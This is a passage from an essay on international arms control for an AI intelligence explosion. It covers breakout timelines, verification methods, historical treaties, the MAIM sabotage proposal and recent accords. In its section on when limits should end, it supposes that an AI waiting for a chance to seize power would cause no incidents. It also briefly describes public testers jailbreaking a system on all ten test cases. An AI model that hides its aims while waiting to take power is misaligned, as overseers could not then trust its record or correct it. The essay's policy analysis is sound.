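| H100s in the hidden data centre | Today's algorithms | Algorithms nine times as efficient |
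|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 years | 3.6 years |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 130 days |
| 100,000 | 117 days | 13 days |

The table shows that smaller data centres, which are harder to find, would also take longer to train a dangerous system, so inspectors would have more time to look for them. Nobody knows how much training such a system would take, though, and a project that started from a stolen or existing model could finish sooner. Better algorithms would also shorten the time, which is a reason to limit research on them even if nobody can enforce the limit perfectly.

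The draft sets short deadlines for dealing with suspicions. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then orders an inspection, the state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The whole process could take about a week, which is quick enough for most of the cases in the table but leaves little time to respond in the fastest one. These deadlines apply only after somebody has noticed suspicious activity, which could take much longer.

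The procedure also has a gap because the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Other states could treat this as evidence of a violation, as Baker and colleagues note they do in nuclear non-proliferation, but they still would not know what was inside the building.

States could gain far more time by destroying AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for a breakout. They decided against this because the chips also have safe and valuable uses, and because they were optimistic that inspectors could monitor them. The case for destroying chips is stronger if monitoring turns out to be weak.

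### What is ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement on large-scale AI. They hope to combine these methods so that a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon, but depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but some people lie well |
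| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with the declared work | Early tests on single chips |
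| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy record of what it has done | Basic versions exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |

Verification methods that rely on people are nearly ready, but most of those that rely on technology are not. This is a problem because automated research would make the first group less effective and the second more necessary. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure features for chips would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Once the features were developed, manufacturers would still have to build new chips or modify old ones.

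An agreement could start without this technology. Inspectors would work inside the data centres, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors could not identify. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming that it is doing something harmless. But this rule would also shut down chips that serve ordinary customers, and the less verification research governments have done beforehand, the more of those chips would have to be switched off.

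## Would states join an agreement and keep to it?

Inspectors can tell governments whether a rival is cheating, but they cannot make anyone sign an agreement or stay in it. States usually compete in military technology without any limits. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines why some exceptions have worked, comparing cases from ancient Hindu bans on poisoned arrows to modern nuclear treaties. It is about military uses of AI rather than an intelligence explosion, but most of the conditions for success it identifies apply to both.

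### What made earlier limits work

States want limits when a weapon's horror, or the instability it causes, outweighs its military value. Military value is usually the deciding factor. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but armies were using them widely by the end of the twelfth century because a crossbow let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight. Poison gas also has military value, because troops fight badly in gas masks, but most states have given it up because they dislike the suffering it causes and expect an enemy to use it too.

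Even states that want a limit need a clear definition of it, the practical ability to comply, and some way to see whether others are complying. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree.

| Limit | Result | What seems to have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbows, 1097 and 1139 | Failed | The weapon was too useful |
| Bombing undefended cities, 1907 | Failed | The rule allowed some bombing, and states widened their targets in wartime |
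| Gas in war, 1925 | Largely held in the Second World War | "No gas" is a clear line, and each side feared retaliation |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1970 | Mostly held, with nine nuclear states instead of the 25 to 30 that many expected | Bombs are hard to build, and inspectors check |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Held during the Cold War, then collapsed | Only two states had to agree |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Held | Armies can still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily |

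Whether an arms control agreement was legally binding made little difference to whether states kept to it. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of a rival's response restrains states more than law does.

### Which conditions AI meets

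Only a few countries would have to agree at first, because the United States and China lead in AI and a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. An agreement on AI development would also limit what states build in peacetime, as the American-Soviet missile treaties did. Complicated rules like the ones in those treaties tend to survive better in peacetime than in war.

A clear line is harder to draw. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence, so "no superintelligence" is a less clear rule than "no gas". A cap on computing power is easy to state, but as algorithms improve, developers can build more capable systems without exceeding it. Similarly, states banned projectiles that spread gas in 1899, and in the First World War Germany released it from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans on new technology work better when they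 address a weapon's purpose than when they depend on technical details. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to do both, by banning work towards superintelligence and letting a technical body adjust the limits on computing power.

Retaliation in kind also works less well for AI than for chemical weapons. A state that suffers a gas attack can use gas the following week, but restarting an AI programme after catching a rival secretly developing AI helps only if the rival is not already too far ahead.

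The biggest obstacle is the value that governments see in advanced AI. AI differs from the other cases, such as the crossbow, because it could turn on its owner. If leaders believed they would probably lose control of a superintelligence, it would have no military value to them, and they would want a ban even if they were sure of winning the race. If they believe they can control it, it may be the most valuable weapon ever built. Scher and colleagues base their case on the first belief, but they judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

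Governments may not change their minds in time. They did not fully grasp how terrible gas and nuclear weapons were until somebody used them. A serious accident with a weaker AI might persuade them earlier, but only if they took it as a warning about stronger systems rather than a fault for engineers to fix.

### Punishing a violation

Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, making the state give up AI chips, or calling for sanctions. Member states could also restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these measures failed, or there was no time to try them, another state could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

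The draft allows force only if it is necessary and proportionate, avoids harm to civilians where practical, and is not a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards.

A state would not need the Council's permission before acting against another state. This prevents the United States or China from vetoing action against itself, but it also lets a single government start a conflict based on its own intelligence reports. The review offers little protection if the attacker sits on the Council, because the Council decides by consensus.

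Scher and colleagues point out that states already take such measures. Iran faced years of sanctions over its nuclear programme, a cyberattack that wrecked many of its centrifuges in 2010, and Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025. However, nobody has tried this against a country as powerful as the United States or China.

Sanctions can also fail against a weak state. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept building more despite the sanctions that followed. The problem is worse with AI, because a successful violator might become too powerful to punish.

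Suppose a forbidden weapon is worth 100 to a state, and the state loses 120 if others impose sanctions for building it. If others are sure to find out eventually and can impose the sanctions even after the state has the weapon, building it always leaves the state worse off. Now suppose others can no longer punish the state once it has the weapon. The state then gains 100 if it finishes undetected and loses 120 if others catch it in time, so it gains on average by cheating whenever the chance of being caught in time is below about 45%. If the weapon is worth 1,000 because it brings lasting military dominance, that threshold rises to about 89%.

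Doubling the sanctions in that last case lowers the figure only to about 81%. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on noticing a breakout early and being able to stop it. A state that feared losing control of its AI would value success much less, so it would be easier to deter. Scher and colleagues want force available mainly for states that think a recklessly built superintelligence would serve them.

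### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which could begin without a treaty. A state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would sabotage the project, starting with covert methods and moving on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres or power plants. If each side expected this, neither would make such a bid.

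MAIM's name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which threatens revenge after an attack. MAIM instead threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on punishing a state that has already won. It can also work between governments that don't trust each other enough to sign an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a general halt to AI development as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". The forum post *superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom* quotes this verdict and objects that their own proposal sounds like a "Hot War".

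Other critics doubt that governments could see what they were supposed to deter. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its main objection, and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists limited visibility alongside unclear red lines and the difficulty of knowing who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja, who support deterrence, reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it.

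That answer is right about stopping a project but less convincing about keeping the peace. Karl Mueller, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, notes that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. If states secretly sabotage one another's data centres, a government might also mistake an ordinary fire or software failure for an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja favor a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design their successors without people. Companies are approaching this gradually, and people still supervise the research that AI leads. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge when that supervision had become a formality, even though the same chips would be running in the same buildings before and after. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, where Scher works, calls such red lines unclear and impossible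 to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive. Small early attacks could also show a rival that it had gone too far. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that cut off power, whereas a government that crossed a red line inside a laboratory might reasonably hope to go undetected.

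A rival would also need time to respond. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would be too fast. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. A rival could act within a few months, but it might have to do so before it was sure of the facts.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different difficulty, which is that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop, because it loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100, and failing or giving up is worth 0. Even with a 95% chance of sabotage, the attempt is worth 5 on average, which is better than giving up. If the attempt also brings a loss of 10 whether or not it succeeds, it is worth −5, and the state does better to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on losses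 of this kind. A state that wanted to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

Sabotage becomes less effective as software improves. An attacker can destroy chips, but the victim keeps any algorithms it has stored elsewhere. If those algorithms have become nine times as efficient, the victim can lose eight-ninths of its chips and still do as much as it could before the algorithms improved. In a software intelligence explosion, an attack would have to come early or be very large to be effective.

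A large attack could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies learn to resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles will remain, and the arrangement will become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But weak security also makes a powerful model easier to steal.

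MAIM is most plausible as a temporary measure. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope it will give states some years to set up verification. The draft treaty also allows sabotage and air strikes as a last resort, so the two proposals differ mainly in order. Scher and colleagues would have states agree on limits first and authorise force to defend them, while Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of force to push states towards limits.

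### When should the limits end?

States are more likely to accept limits if they know how they can get out of them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed earlier treaties and found none that stated the conditions under which its restrictions would no longer be necessary. Most stated only how long they lasted or how a dissatisfied member could leave.

The 1991 START treaty cut the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. It had a 15-year term, which the parties could extend by five years at a time, and either could leave earlier with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its "supreme interests" at risk. The long term suited missiles because a limit on warheads has much the same effect after 15 years as on the first day. If AI training became three times as efficient every year, a fixed cap on computing power would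 allow about 14 million times as much effective compute after 15 years.

Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a cap, partly by how well each tracks the real danger. Each condition also gives states and companies an incentive to act in a particular way.

| Limits relax when | Tracks the danger? | Easy to check? | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term ends | Poorly | Yes | Preparing to race on the day it ends |
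| AI has caused no serious incidents | Moderately | Yes | Preventing incidents, but also hiding or staging them |
| A joint global project exists | Moderately | Yes | Cooperation, but also holding out for better terms |
| Safety research has made enough progress | Well | Partly | Safety research, but also work aimed only at passing the test |

A fixed term could recreate the hardware overhang that worried Shulman and Sandberg. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year through a five-year halt, it would be about 390 times as large at the end. Developers could then start training runs far bigger than any before, without having spent the intervening years learning to control slightly stronger systems. The draft treaty would let the Council limit chip production, which would reduce the danger.

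An absence of incidents shows at best that the permitted systems are safe. It is little evidence about the stronger systems that would follow, and an AI waiting for a better chance to seize power would also cause no incidents. A high number of incidents can mislead too, because anyone who wanted the limits to stay could add to the total. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious people.

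With a joint project, the world's leading developers would no longer have to cut corners to beat one another, but they would still have to decide when it was safe to go further. If the agreement required named countries to take part, any one of them could keep the limits in place by refusing.

The limits are supposed to lead to progress in safety, so such progress is the most sensible condition, but nobody has a good test for it. Finke describes an attempt to measure resistance to misuse in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system. None of them got harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

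Because of this, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions. If members could not agree on the organisation's proposals after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state that wanted to race again could therefore reject every proposal and wait. By contrast, the draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and loosening it requires a consensus of the Council, so one member that preferred the halt could prolong it.

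They also disagree about how easily a state should be able to leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. But under the earlier breakout assumptions, 100,000 H100s could train a dangerous system in about four months. Scher and colleagues require a year's notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. They found no precedent for such terms. A state determined to leave might ignore these terms, so they also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

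### The case against arms control for AI

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects AI arms control altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, so counting and capping it like missiles makes no sense. The same model can write a legal brief and plan a fraud, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. The paper discloses that Claude largely wrote the part containing this argument.

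The objection is strong against rules about how people use AI, but weaker against a limit on training large new models, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips whatever the model is for. It becomes stronger again once existing models can do AI research themselves, because that research looks like any other use. Scher and colleagues accept that checking how people use models may become very difficult or even impossible if capabilities keep advancing before an agreement starts.

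Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and a poor Soviet record on arms control. There is good evidence of Soviet violations. Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted to violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal system of inspection.

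That history is a reason to insist on inspection, and the draft treaty is already written on the assumption that both sides will suspect each other. It gives the United States and China all the inspection data so that each can reach its own conclusions. Dodge and Hochberg argue that such inspection cannot work, because computing power, models and talent are not open to inspections or ceilings. Yet they want the United States to deny China advanced chips through export controls, which also requires knowing where the chips go. They describe smuggling and the rental of restricted chips through cloud services, and both practices weaken the case for export controls as much as the case for a treaty.

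Their argument about who gains is stronger. China is behind in AI, so the United States would lose more from a halt, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead. An American government that trusted itself to control superintelligence would have little reason to do that. However, Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over key parts of the chip industry will lose half its strength in five to ten years. If so, the United States could get better terms now than later.

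Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing for Perry World House and RAND, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike and are used throughout the economy, so inspectors could tell them apart only by examining secrets that no state wants to reveal. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware or safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to large markets.

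This could make AI weapons easier to regulate, but it would do little about an intelligence explosion, which could begin in a civilian laboratory. To address that risk, inspectors need to distinguish large training runs from other work, rather than military AI from civilian AI. Starting with a small club is still a useful idea, and the draft treaty's Council of two follows similar reasoning.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, questions whether slowing down is desirable. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before very advanced AI arrives, when states may misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, replies in effect that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps's argument is mainly about war between states and does little to address fears about the AI itself.

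### How far governments have gone

No agreement in force comes close to controlling an intelligence explosion. The most recent American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord is less ambitious than its name suggests, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

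Auditors inside the leading companies could be valuable because they might notice research speeding up before any foreign inspector could. But the companies hire them, and the December deadlines don't limit training runs or automated research. The accord also gives an American company no assurance that a Chinese competitor will slow down.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could help governments recognise a warning, but the agreement lacks the two states whose participation matters most for a halt.

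Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Al Jazeera reported that he wanted the framework backed by independent oversight. His proposal is the broadest of the recent ones and the least developed, and he cannot compel governments to adopt it.

| | United States and China | Limits on computing power or research | Checks |
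|---|---|---|---|
| What control would need | Both, then nearly every other state | Both | Inspectors with access to chips and laboratories |
| White House Accord | American companies | None in the steps due by January | Auditors that the companies hire |
| Paris Call | Neither signed | None | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| UN appeal | Open to both | Still to be negotiated | Independent oversight, if states agree |

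In 2024, the United States and China agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. The agreement is a useful precedent because successful arms control often builds on earlier agreements, but it covers only one use of AI, and neither side can easily check whether the other complies. In 2025, the two countries' public positions moved apart. US Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That July, the two governments published rival plans within days of each other. China's plan called for international cooperation and a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as an attempt to write the rules in China's favor.

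The draft treaty's suggested path would start with joint declarations, which are modest compared with a halt. Some company leaders would welcome more than that. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favored slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.
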